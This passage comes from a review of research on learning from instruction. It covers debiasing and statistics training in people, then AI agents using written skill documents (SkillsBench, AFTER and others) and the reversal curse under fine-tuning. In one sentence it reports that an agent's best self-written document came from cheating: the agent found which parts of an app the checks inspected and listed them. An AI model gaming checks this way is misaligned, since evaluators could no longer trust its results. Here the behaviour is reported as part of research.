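The rule and the examples worked about equally well, and their effects added up. The one-sentence definition made no reliable difference, which suggests that a book consisting mainly of maxims may not teach much.

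The kind of problem also affected how often people thought of a statistical idea, but had little effect on how well they then used it. Across all the groups, 75% of answers were statistical when the problem involved an obvious element of chance, such as a slot machine or a lottery. This fell to 48% for measurable matters such as sport or car repairs, and to 33% for personal judgements such as which college one would like. Training raised the percentages for all three by similar amounts, although every worked example was about measurable matters. A second experiment, with 166 students, varied the kind of example, and again people improved no more on the kind they had studied than on the others.

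Such broad transfer is unusual, and Fong and colleagues warned against expecting it everywhere. People took the test right after the lesson, and the trained groups also got a note saying that the law might help with many of the problems. Fong and colleagues had also picked problems that some untrained people could already solve.

Their last experiment removed the reminder. They telephoned 193 men who were taking a statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and said that they were conducting a survey of students' opinions on sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. Many people say that success has made him lazy. The statistical explanation is that an outstanding season usually takes luck as well as skill, and the luck seldom repeats. If r is the correlation between one season and the next, the best guess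 is

second season = average + r × (first season − average)

If the league batting average is .260 and the correlation between seasons is 0.5 (both invented numbers), a player who hits .320 in his first season should hit about .290 in his second. That is still good, but it looks like a slump.

At the start of term, 16% of the students gave a statistical answer, and at the end 37% did. On a similar question about batting averages, the share rose from 50% to 70%. The course made no difference on two others, about squash and about marriage and athletic performance, and Fong and colleagues couldn't explain why. The study also had no comparison group taking a different course. Even so, it is fair evidence that students used statistical reasoning unprompted, since none of them suspected that the survey had anything to do with statistics.

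Longer training seems to work in a similar way. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found that graduate study in psychology and medicine greatly improved people's reasoning about everyday statistical problems, while chemistry did not. Chemistry students learn as much, but they get less practice with evidence as messy as that of ordinary life.

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues had argued in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983) that people already have rough, intuitive versions of statistical rules and use them when chance is plainly at work. For example, a child who has met many dogs trusts that experience more than a single encounter. On this view, the 25-minute lesson mostly taught people to apply a rule they already had to cases where they had been failing to use it. Fong and colleagues admitted that it is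 hard to prove whether a lesson has taught people something or reminded them of it. But if the lesson had only reminded people, a mere reminder should have worked as well as the full lesson, and it did not.

### One session against common biases

Daniel Kahneman, whose research with Amos Tversky made such errors famous, doubted that lessons like these would change much outside the classroom. He thought people might learn to correct a bias when prompted but would fall back into it without reminders.

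Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared two ways of teaching people about biases that affect intelligence analysts. One was a 30-minute video that defined each bias, acted it out and suggested remedies. The other was a detective game lasting about an hour, in which players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each level, the game showed players how biased their decisions had been and gave them further problems with immediate feedback.

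In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training session, and 196 of them also took the follow-up test eight weeks later. The game's effect was 1.68 immediately after training and 1.11 at the follow-up, while the video's was 0.69 and 0.66. A second game and video, about different biases, each had an effect of about 1.7 immediately and 1.1 after 12 weeks. These figures compare each person's results before and after training. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking similar tests repeatedly.

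Part of the first experiment tested six forms of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The game taught three of them. Eight weeks later, players were still less biased on the three untaught forms, with an effect of 0.65. The effect on the taught forms was only 0.24, perhaps because the tests differed in difficulty.

The video taught people to recognise and name the biases better than the game did. On a test of that knowledge immediately afterwards, viewers of the first video averaged 69 out of 100 and players of the first game averaged 59. But the players made less biased judgements, so here practice with feedback improved people's use of what they had learned more than a clearer explanation did.

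Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested Kahneman's doubt in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Business students in Paris signed up for a session with the detective game, and during the same weeks their ordinary course included a case about a motor-racing team. Nobody told them that the two were connected. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a launch in cold weather. Each student had to decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw and accept a certain loss. A graph of engine failures showed no clear link with temperature. Students had to compare that graph with a second one, of the races without failures, to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in such cold.

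In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the 182 students who had played the game chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet played it. The article described this as a 29% reduction, but the abstract on the journal's page now gives 19%, which fits the raw figures. Students who had played six or seven weeks earlier did about as well as those who had played within the previous 11 days. Students who had played wrote fewer arguments for racing than those who had not, but not reliably more arguments against it.

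The students chose their own sessions, so those in the trained group may already have been more careful people. The trained students scored a little higher on a test of reflective thinking, though that might also be an effect of the game. Sellier and colleagues checked by comparing only students who played the game within three days before or after the case. Among these 94 students, 48% of those already trained chose to race, compared with 73% of those not yet trained. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

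The study is the best evidence here that a lesson can change a later decision in a different setting without any reminder. But the change was limited, since most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. The decision was also a class exercise in which no real engine was at risk.

Experts may benefit too. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a 40-minute session to more than half of the people who assess national risks for one European government, and to students of risk. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. But they took the second test soon after the session, and this study also had no untrained group.

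Morewedge worked on all three studies, and evidence from other researchers is less encouraging. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 adequate studies that followed people for at least two weeks, and only one that tested transfer to different tasks and contexts. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, collected 54 randomised trials with almost 11,000 students. Training reduced biased answers by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the middle of an untrained group to about the 60th percentile. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods.

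*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, by members of that team, reports that games did better than lectures and that students needed to make decisions and find out at once where they had gone wrong. It also reports that confirmation bias hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the results from the detective game. That game may be unusually good, or trials that assign some people at random to an untrained group may produce smaller effects.

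### A semester of practice

A longer course had much larger effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 American undergraduates in a critical-thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The critical-thinking class taught five rules, each in two stages.

The teacher first chose a case that most students already judged correctly. For the sunk-cost rule, which says that money or effort that can't be recovered is no reason to continue, the case might be a young person who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already put in. Students usually stated and defended the rule themselves, then committed to it. They also learned a short slogan for each rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

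For the rest of the semester, students worked on harder cases, in which they were less likely to notice that a rule applied. The cases were mixed together so that students couldn't tell from the day's topic which rule to use. When students got one wrong, the teacher asked whether it wasn't just like the easy case. Most of the course was therefore practice in noticing that a rule applied, the step at which Fong and colleagues' participants had differed most.

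On the test, students read some facts and a conclusion, then rated how much reason the facts gave for accepting it, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one item, crime fell 3% after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had worked. Low ratings were correct. Before the course, both groups averaged between 4.3 and 5.5 on the four rules below.

| Rule | Trained, end of course | Others, end of course | Trained, 16 months later | Others, 16 months later |
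|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone does not show a cause | 2.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Ignore sunk costs | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Compare an option with the alternatives | 2.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

Both groups did well from the start on the fifth rule, about independent events such as coin tosses, and the course did not improve performance on it. At the end of the course, the trained students rated two sound arguments about as highly as before, so they had not just become suspicious of everything.

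The students chose their own classes, and only 28 of the trained ones answered the last survey. Each survey had only one question per rule, and the one at the end of the course repeated the questions from the start. The survey after 16 months had new questions, but they also asked students to judge an argument, which is a strong hint. The results therefore show that students retained the knowledge and could apply it to new examples, but not that they used it unprompted when deciding whether to leave a job.

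The studies found fairly consistently that people learn most from a rule together with worked examples, followed by practice on varied cases with quick feedback. A book can supply the rule and the examples, and readers can set themselves practice, but a book can't respond to a particular reader's mistakes. The most successful lessons also started from judgements that people already made correctly. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, trained people on ten biases by having them compare analogous cases. Four weeks later only their statistical reasoning had improved, so a good method doesn't guarantee results with every kind of error.

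### What blind adults learn from other people

In all these studies the learners had ordinary experience of the things they were learning to think about. Adults blind from birth show how much people can learn about something they have never experienced, such as colour.

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults to arrange animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. In 2019 they reported that the blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour.

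Colour is a surprising exception if blind people learn what animals look like by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found it the easiest of these features to describe. The pattern of disagreements suggested instead that blind participants used common sense to work out an animal's appearance from second-hand information about what kind of animal it was and where it lived. They would infer, for instance, that bats have the texture of mice and the shape of birds.

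In a second study, from 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign is red. Reporting bias may partly explain this, since sighted people have little reason to mention such things. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to be the same colour than two cars are. They also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's colour serves a purpose while a car's is a matter of taste. The blind adults had learned the general principles of colour from other people's words better than they had learned the individual facts.

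The participants had learned about colour over a lifetime of conversation, not from a lesson in adulthood, and no one can say which remarks mattered. They also knew a great deal at first hand about fruit, animals, road signs and what people want from a car, so they could connect what they heard about colour to that knowledge.

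## Written advice given to a finished AI system

In-context instruction is the closest machine counterpart of handing an adult a manual. It doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the text from the input restores the original model. An experimenter can therefore run the same model on the same task with and without the text. None of the training studies with people could make as clean a comparison, because a person can't be returned to the state they were in before instruction.

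The idea of improving a program by giving it advice is almost as old as AI. "Programs with Common Sense" proposed a program called the advice taker, which would improve just by being told something relevant. The adviser would need to know little about how the program worked or what it had heard before. In McCarthy's example, someone at a desk at home wants to go to the airport. The program has statements about where the desk, the car and the airport are and about when one can walk or drive, and it concludes that the person should walk to the car and drive. McCarthy counted a program as having common sense if it worked out for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what people told it and what it already knew.

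For decades, the difficulty was giving a program the background knowledge it needed to use advice. McCarthy's advice taker needed this knowledge in a formal language, and Cyc's builders spent 40 years writing it down that way. A language model gets its background knowledge from pretraining and can take advice in ordinary English, so researchers can now test McCarthy's proposal on a large scale.

### A grammar book for a very small language

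One way to see what advice adds is to test a model on a subject it can hardly have encountered before. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) chose Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave language models several hundred pages of reference materials written by field linguists and asked for translations. A program scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shared with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for a person who had learned from the same materials.

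Reading a grammar book gave a finished model some ability to translate a language that was new to it. Such a book contains both explanations of the rules and example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* and found that almost all the improvement came from the example sentences. They found no evidence that the models could use the explanations to translate. Grammatical information did help with questions about grammar itself, such as whether a sentence was well formed.

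People do better with rules, at least in the lessons on the law of large numbers, where an abstract rule helped about as much as worked examples. Translation may favour examples more than most tasks, because a sentence paired with its translation supplies vocabulary as well as grammar. The models were also much weaker than today's.

### SkillsBench

By 2026 the usual form of written advice was the skill document, a file of procedures that an AI agent can open while it works. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 and other companies adopted it. The agent first sees only the document's name and a one-line description, and it opens the full text if the description seems relevant. Some come with scripts that the agent can run. Most are short, with a median length of about 1,200 tokens.

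Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how much written advice helps AI agents. They collected 87 tasks from professional work, such as analysing stock filings or detecting intruders on a network, and estimated that more than 80 would take a human specialist at least an hour. Contributors supplied documents of advice about each class of problem, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. The task instructions never mentioned the documents, so the agent had to find them in a folder and decide whether to use them.

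Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its files and tools. Each pairing attempted every task three times with the documents and three times without, for 9,396 runs in all. A fixed set of automated checks decided whether each run passed. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the documents and 50.5% with them. All 18 pairings improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

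Raw differences are hard to compare when the starting points differ, so Li and colleagues also computed a normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a configuration achieved:

g = (pass rate with documents − pass rate without) / (100 − pass rate without)

OpenAI's Codex harness with the model GPT-5.5 went from 46.8% to 66.5%. It gained 19.7 points out of a possible 53.2, so its normalised gain was g = 19.7 / 53.2, or 37%. The model GLM 5.1 in another harness gained more points, 25.7, but started lower, at 32.7%, so its normalised gain was almost the same, 38%.

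In the flood-risk task, agents had to use US government records of water flow to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a document, they invented simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. With a document that named the distribution American hydrologists use for this and the software functions that compute it, 68.5% passed. A language model might well name the distribution if asked which one hydrologists use. The agents either didn't check whether the field had a standard method or lacked the information that it did.

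| Field | Without documents | With documents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
| Media production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to pretraining. They argue that models have trained on much more text about software and mathematics than about, say, scientific signal processing, so a document helps more with signal processing. This is plausible, and starting scores alone don't explain the pattern, since natural science started higher than software and still gained far more. But nobody measured how much text on each field the models had trained on.

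The average gain was also measured under favourable conditions. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance or on which the documents made no measurable difference. The documents came from the best quarter of those available and had a mean quality score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for documents in general. Li and colleagues did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would have had any effect. SkillsBench therefore shows how much expert advice can help when the advice is good and the task needs it.

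Even then, longer documents helped less. Documents of short or standard length raised pass rates by about 20 percentage points, and detailed ones by 14.5. The most comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7, though only five tasks had documents that long. On the ten tasks with the largest gains, the useful features were a script with sensible default settings, the right data source, and the exact file format that the checks required. This is consistent with the grammar-book result, in that material an agent could copy helped more than explanation.

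### What a document changes in the agent's behaviour

A document could help an agent by supplying a fact it lacked or by getting it to do things it already knew how to do. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, tried to tell these apart. They compared runs in 528 sets. In each set, the same agent did the same task with no help, with a cleaned-up record of earlier runs, and with a short skill document based on those earlier runs. A language model then judged how the document had affected each run.

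In 65.7% of cases, the document gave the agent an order of steps, a checklist or a way to test the result, which Jiang and colleagues call a procedural anchor. It supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5% of cases. With a document, failures in setting up the software a task needed fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and wrong output formats fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the logic of a solution hardly changed, at 8.3% without a document and 7.4% with one.

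These documents came from the agents' own earlier runs, so they could seldom contain anything an agent couldn't find out for itself. Expert documents like the one on flood risk probably supply more facts. Still, the result bears on the difference between having knowledge and using it. An agent that knows how to check a file format may not do so, and a line of text can be enough to prompt it.

### Documents that agents write for themselves

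A model that already has most of the knowledge might be able to write its own manual. Li and colleagues tested this with three agent configurations. One session of the agent received the task and a guide to writing skill documents, and was told to write documents for that type of task without solving it. A new session then attempted the task with only those documents. Pass rates were lower than with no documents, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert documents had raised pass rates on the same configurations by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

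Li and colleagues read a small number of these runs to find out why. In the GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs they examined, 10 of 12 agents never opened or mentioned the documents. Claude wrote its document and solved the task in the same trial. On one task, the agent used up the trial on its document, although it had produced a correct answer along the way and left it in a temporary folder.

When agents did use their documents, some followed mistakes in them without question. On a task about the mass of a scanned object, the document warned firmly that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both runs trusted the script and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert document warned against this assumption, but Li and colleagues later changed the check to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task was less clear than it looked.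 The best result for a self-written document came from a kind of cheating, in which the first session found out which parts of an app the checks inspected and listed them all.

Other results suggest that the loss is real but usually smaller. An earlier version of SkillsBench, cited in *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a loss of 1.3 points. *Skill∞* (2026) reports 42.9% on SkillsBench with self-written documents and 45.5% with none. It also describes a method that starts from a generic text and improves it automatically. The resulting documents reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written ones. So models can write useful documents, but a single attempt in advance is a poor way to get them.

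### AFTER and its model-written documents

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (June 2026) seems to point the other way. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues built AFTER, a set of 382 workplace tasks covering six jobs, such as project manager and data scientist. They also wrote 22 general documents on matters such as handling PDF files or querying databases, each in two versions, one adapted by hand from public sources and one drafted by a language model. They then gave 13 models each task with the handcrafted version, with the model-drafted version and with neither.

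In the four jobs where documents mattered most, model-written documents beat handcrafted ones in 37 of 52 comparisons. The model-written documents produced a gain of 3.7 points, as a simple average over those jobs and models, and the handcrafted ones produced a gain of 0.4.

The handcrafted documents in AFTER hardly helped, while the expert ones in SkillsBench added 16.6 points, so a document that beats AFTER's may still fall short of an expert's. The tests also differed. In AFTER, the document was always in the model's input, so the model could not overlook it. The model gave a single answer without tools, so advice to run a script or check a file was of little use. A general guide to PDF files also contains fewer potentially wrong guesses about a particular task.

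### Does experience explain the difference?

Experience is the obvious explanation for the gap between experts and the agents in SkillsBench. An expert who writes a document about flood risk has estimated flood risk before, while the agents wrote about tasks they had been told not to try. Several studies can be used to test this explanation.

AFTER is the first evidence against experience as the whole explanation. Belikova and colleagues ran their comparison before revising any document based on task runs, and the model-written ones still helped a little. Documents written from reading alone did worse in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Six models used five methods to turn manuals and code repositories into skill documents, which a separate model then used to solve tasks. On tasks about code, average pass rates for the five methods ranged from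 10.8% to 14.4%, compared with 13.8% without a document. On tasks about manuals, they ranged from 21.4% to 25.0%, compared with 23.4% without one. The material did contain what an agent needed, since the researchers had kept only tasks that an agent could pass with a reference document they had refined by testing it.

Jiang and colleagues made each document from five earlier runs and varied how many of the five had succeeded. They tested two agents on three benchmarks. In all six combinations, documents from five successes beat having no document, by 10.8 to 29.2 points, and documents from five failures did worse than no document, by 2.3 to 10.9 points.

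The writer also had to know which runs had succeeded. In one test with three successes and two failures, Gemini passed 74.6% of runs when the document's writer had been told the outcomes, 40.0% when it had not, and 50.0% with no document. Advice written without knowing the outcomes was therefore worse than no advice in this test. Similarly, people in the debiasing studies needed to find out at once where they had gone wrong. But Jiang and colleagues tested the documents on tasks matched to the runs behind them, so a document based on five successes may contain something close to a working solution.

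Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Over Plans*, looked for what distinguishes a good document from a bad one when both come from experience. A strong model tried each task up to seven times, keeping notes on what it had learned and what it planned next, and wrote a document once it succeeded. Weaker models then used the document. For every document the researchers compared the frequency of its words with two other texts: the commands that had worked, and the plans in the strong model's notes. They combined these measures into an index,

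index = z(match with working commands) − z(match with plans) − z(repetition)

where repetition measures how little the notes and the failures changed from one attempt to the next, and z converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its average. Among tasks that took the strong model several attempts, documents that stayed close to the working commands and far from the plans raised the weaker models' reward by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Documents with the opposite pattern raised it by 0.03. More attempts did not reliably help, and gains became erratic after the third. This fits the results from SkillsBench, where the self-written documents could contain nothing but plans.

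The largest test came in November 2026 from Zep AI, which sells a service for making such documents. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt tasks in three benchmarks and made documents only from runs that an outside check had confirmed as successes. Three cheaper models did the same tasks with and without the documents, at several settings for how long they could reason. Pass rates were higher with the documents in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

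Most of the gain came from tasks that the stronger model had solved. In a benchmark about business operations, those tasks improved by 11.0 to 18.2 points, compared with 2.0 to 5.6 points for tasks it had failed. In a benchmark about customer service at a bank, tasks it had passed in all four tries improved by 17.0 points, compared with 0.6 points for tasks it had never passed. Some of that 17.0-point gain may have come from tool names in the documents rather than from procedure. The bank benchmark hides some tools from the agent, and their names end in numbers that nobody could guess. Chalef and colleagues did not measure the effect of the names separately.

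All these gains are on tasks like the ones that produced the documents. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on transfer in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*. They made documents from half of the tasks in each of five fields and tested them on the other half, trying 150 combinations of field, model using the documents and model writing them. The documents helped in 75% of the combinations and hurt performance in 25%, and the average gain was only about 2.3 points. The models that performed best were also not the best writers. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 scored highest without help but wrote the least useful documents, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most useful ones.

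| What the document came from | Tasks in the test | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | The class of problem it covers | +4.1 to +25.7 |
| The agent's expectations before any attempt | The same task | −11.5 to −8.1 |
| Manuals and code, read by a model | Tasks based on that material | −3.0 to +1.6 |
| A model's general knowledge | Everyday office and software work | +3.7 on average |
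| Five failed runs | Matching tasks | −10.9 to −2.3 |
| Five successful runs | Matching tasks | +10.8 to +29.2 |
| A stronger model's confirmed successes | Mostly the same tasks | +4.5 to +18.8 |
| A model's own successes and failures | New tasks in the same field | −5.7 to +14.7, average +2.3 |

The rows come from different models and benchmarks, so small differences between them mean little. Overall, they support experience as an explanation only in a narrow form. Advice helps when it comes from confirmed success on a very similar task, and the benefit shrinks quickly as the tasks become less alike. Advice drawn from failed attempts is worse than no advice. Some of the loss in SkillsBench was unrelated to experience, because the agents never opened the advice they had written.

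### Household tasks

Most of these tasks need professional knowledge rather than common sense. The test closest to everyday life is ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to do chores, such as cooling an apple and putting it on a table. Chalef and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small model, play 204 practice games and made 22 documents from its successes. The document for cooling things lists very simple steps: find the item, pick it up, go to the cooling appliance, open it, cool the item, take it where the user wanted it and stop.

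The model then played in rooms that were new to it, where the documents raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4% overall and from 4% to 65% on tasks that involve heating something. The model had surely read about fridges and stoves during pretraining, so the documents mostly taught it to use what it knew in this particular world. They did not help on tasks with two objects, where its success rate was 41% without them and 37% with them.

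In those games, each prompt also contained one solved example, always of the same simple type, moving an object to a place. When the researchers instead used an example that matched the type of task, the model scored 74.6% with no documents. One matching example helped nearly as much as 22 documents from 204 games, and using both raised the score to 82.8%.

Results from other groups are mixed. Zhou, Dong and colleagues raised success in ALFWorld from 16.7% to 40.0%. But ALFWorld was the weakest of the five fields that Huang and colleagues tested. Documents did harm there in 47% of combinations, and the average gain was about half a point.

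The documents also became specialised to the job whose runs were used to revise them. Belikova and colleagues revised one version of their document on PDF files using runs from project managers' tasks and another using runs from data scientists' tasks. Each version helped in its own job, by 11.7 and 6.2 points respectively, but did harm in the other, by 4.8 to 7.5 points. A project manager mostly wants a summary from a PDF, while a data scientist wants the numbers. Documents based on runs by several different models worked much better for new models than documents based on one model's runs (73.1% against 59.4% at best), which suggests that varied experience helps to remove details that are incidental to particular runs.

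### The saxophone argument

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that written advice can't replace practice. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into one, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thought that no pupil would learn to play this way, however good the notes became, and that users could teach a language model only this way. His human editors, by contrast, had become very good through months of small corrections.

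Researchers who build skill documents largely accept the diagnosis. In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues describe an agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times but treats the next one as new, because it loses what it worked out when each session ends. They use the old distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something, and present skill documents as a way to store know-how.

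One reply to Patel is that passing notes from one pupil to the next has been tried, and it works when the notes come from successful attempts. In his story every pupil fails, and the teacher writes about the failures. Documents from five failed runs did leave the next agent worse off than no notes, but documents from successful runs helped it a great deal. In the Zep study, cheaper models also did better after reading notes from a stronger one.

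Another reply is that a language model, unlike a child with no experience of a saxophone, can already do what its notes describe, such as "check the output format before you finish." A third is that a developer need not rely on notes, because further training can teach the same content by changing the model's weights.

Patel had partly anticipated the first reply. He granted that a model can become quite capable during a session, and that a written summary might preserve some of this in software, where so much of the work is text. He expected such summaries to be brittle elsewhere. The experiments since then can't refute this, because nearly all of them ran on a command line and used a program to check whether each run had succeeded. Even ALFWorld's kitchens are simulated in text. Much everyday judgement has no such check, and success is hard to confirm because people often cannot state the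 rules they follow, as Cyc's builders found when they asked for them.

### Knowing when advice applies

Advice also has to fit the situation, and someone has to judge whether it does. On 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, expert documents lowered the pass rate. The losses were small, at most 7.4 points, and had similar causes. The document described a thorough method where a quick one would have done, drew the agent away from a better approach of its own, or recommended software that the agent could not repair when it broke. Li and colleagues blame documents that give one correct procedure without mentioning when not to use it.

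Jiang, Huang and colleagues found that agents ignored or misapplied a document in 10.0% of the runs that had one. Often the advice was sound, but the agent missed a condition or carried over an assumption that no longer held. They also found that as the number of available documents grew from 5 to 100, the share of opened documents that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The success rate hardly changed (36.4% and 39.3%), so related documents may have partly helped the agents, or the documents may have had little effect on success.

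A better manual can reduce such errors by listing exceptions, but Levesque's objection to manuals applies to the list too, since nobody can foresee every exception. An agent at the stuck traffic light might have a manual with the line "a light that stays red for several minutes is probably broken" and still have to work out, when it hears a marching band, that the advice does not apply.

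## Training a finished AI system on instructional text

Advice in an agent's input has no effect once the task is over. To make it last, a developer can fine-tune the model on it, which puts it into the weights. COMET was trained this way on everyday if-then statements, and Xie and Alanwar used the method to teach object permanence. Fine-tuning is closer than advice in the input to teaching an adult something permanently, but it can fail where the same statement in the input would have worked.

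Take an invented rule: "A violet light above a traffic signal means that the street ahead is closed for a parade." No model can have learned this in pretraining. After a developer has trained a model on the sentence, a tester can check four things:

- **Recall:** can the model finish the sentence "A violet light above a traffic signal means that"?
- **Rephrasing:** can it say what is going on when a driver sees a purple lamp on top of the signal?
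- **Reversal:** can it say how a traffic signal shows that the street ahead is closed for a parade?
- **Use in a decision:** does it choose another route to the grocery shop when there is a violet light at the next junction?

With the sentence in its input, a good model should manage all four, because it can look back at the whole sentence whichever half the question mentions. Training on the sentence works differently. Let A stand for the violet light and B for the closed street. The model predicts text from left to right, so its loss on the sentence is roughly

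L = −ln P(A) − ln P(B | A)

Training therefore directly raises P(B | A), which recall depends on. The reversal question depends on P(A | B), the probability of the violet light after a mention of the closed street, which does not appear in the loss. Training might still raise it, since a network could have learned in pretraining that a fact stated in one order often appears in the other.

### The reversal failure

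The models of 2023 did not learn to recall a fact in the reverse order when fine-tuned on it in only one order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. One group of 30 facts always put the description first, and another always put the name first. The training text worded each fact in 30 different ways.

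The largest GPT-3 named the right person 96.7% of the time when the question followed the order of the training text, but about 0% of the time when the order was reversed. It gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name, so there was no sign of partial learning. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, another family of models, over ten times as much data, and a third group of facts stated in both orders, which might have taught the general pattern. None of this helped. GPT-4 easily reversed a fact when it was in the input.

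Another of their experiments is closer to giving advice. They fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama family on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions, and for 1,000 of these they included an example of someone following the instruction. They then tested whether the models followed the other 100. When the instructions had the form "Answer this question with this answer", the models did so more than 80% of the time. When they had the form "Answer with this when you see this question", the models did so less than 7% of the time, which is probably chance.

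The 80% result shows that text describing a behaviour can produce that behaviour, which is learning by instruction in the full sense. The 7% result is a problem because much everyday advice puts the action first, as in "turn round when you see a violet light". A model like these, trained on that sentence, would probably not turn round when it saw the light.

The same gap appears with real facts. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,000 celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal personal information. But Llama models without such training also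 did much better in one direction.

Later work traced much of the problem to left-to-right prediction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. After fine-tuning, GLM got about 80% of reversals right, while Llama got none. Modifying Llama's fine-tuning raised its score by about 70 points.

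Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping chosen phrases such as names intact. With the same amount of computing, their models were far better at reversing facts than ordinary ones. The researchers also explained that more data doesn't solve the problem because a few things are mentioned very often and most things hardly ever, so even the whole internet states many facts in only one order.

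### The same facts in context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, systematically compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its input. They mostly used nonsense words so that pretraining could not help. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, without showing it the options.

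The first test repeated the celebrity experiment, with 3,600 training examples and a choice of four names. With all the examples in its input, the model was nearly perfect at reversals. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the question was, and this learned preference interfered with its use of the facts.

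The model also did better on two other sets when it read the statements in context than when it was fine-tuned on them. One set had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each appearing ten times. The other had 69 pairs of statements from which a third follows, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Fine-tuning on these pairs produced some correct conclusions, perhaps because a few of them resemble common word patterns, but far fewer than reading the pairs in context did.

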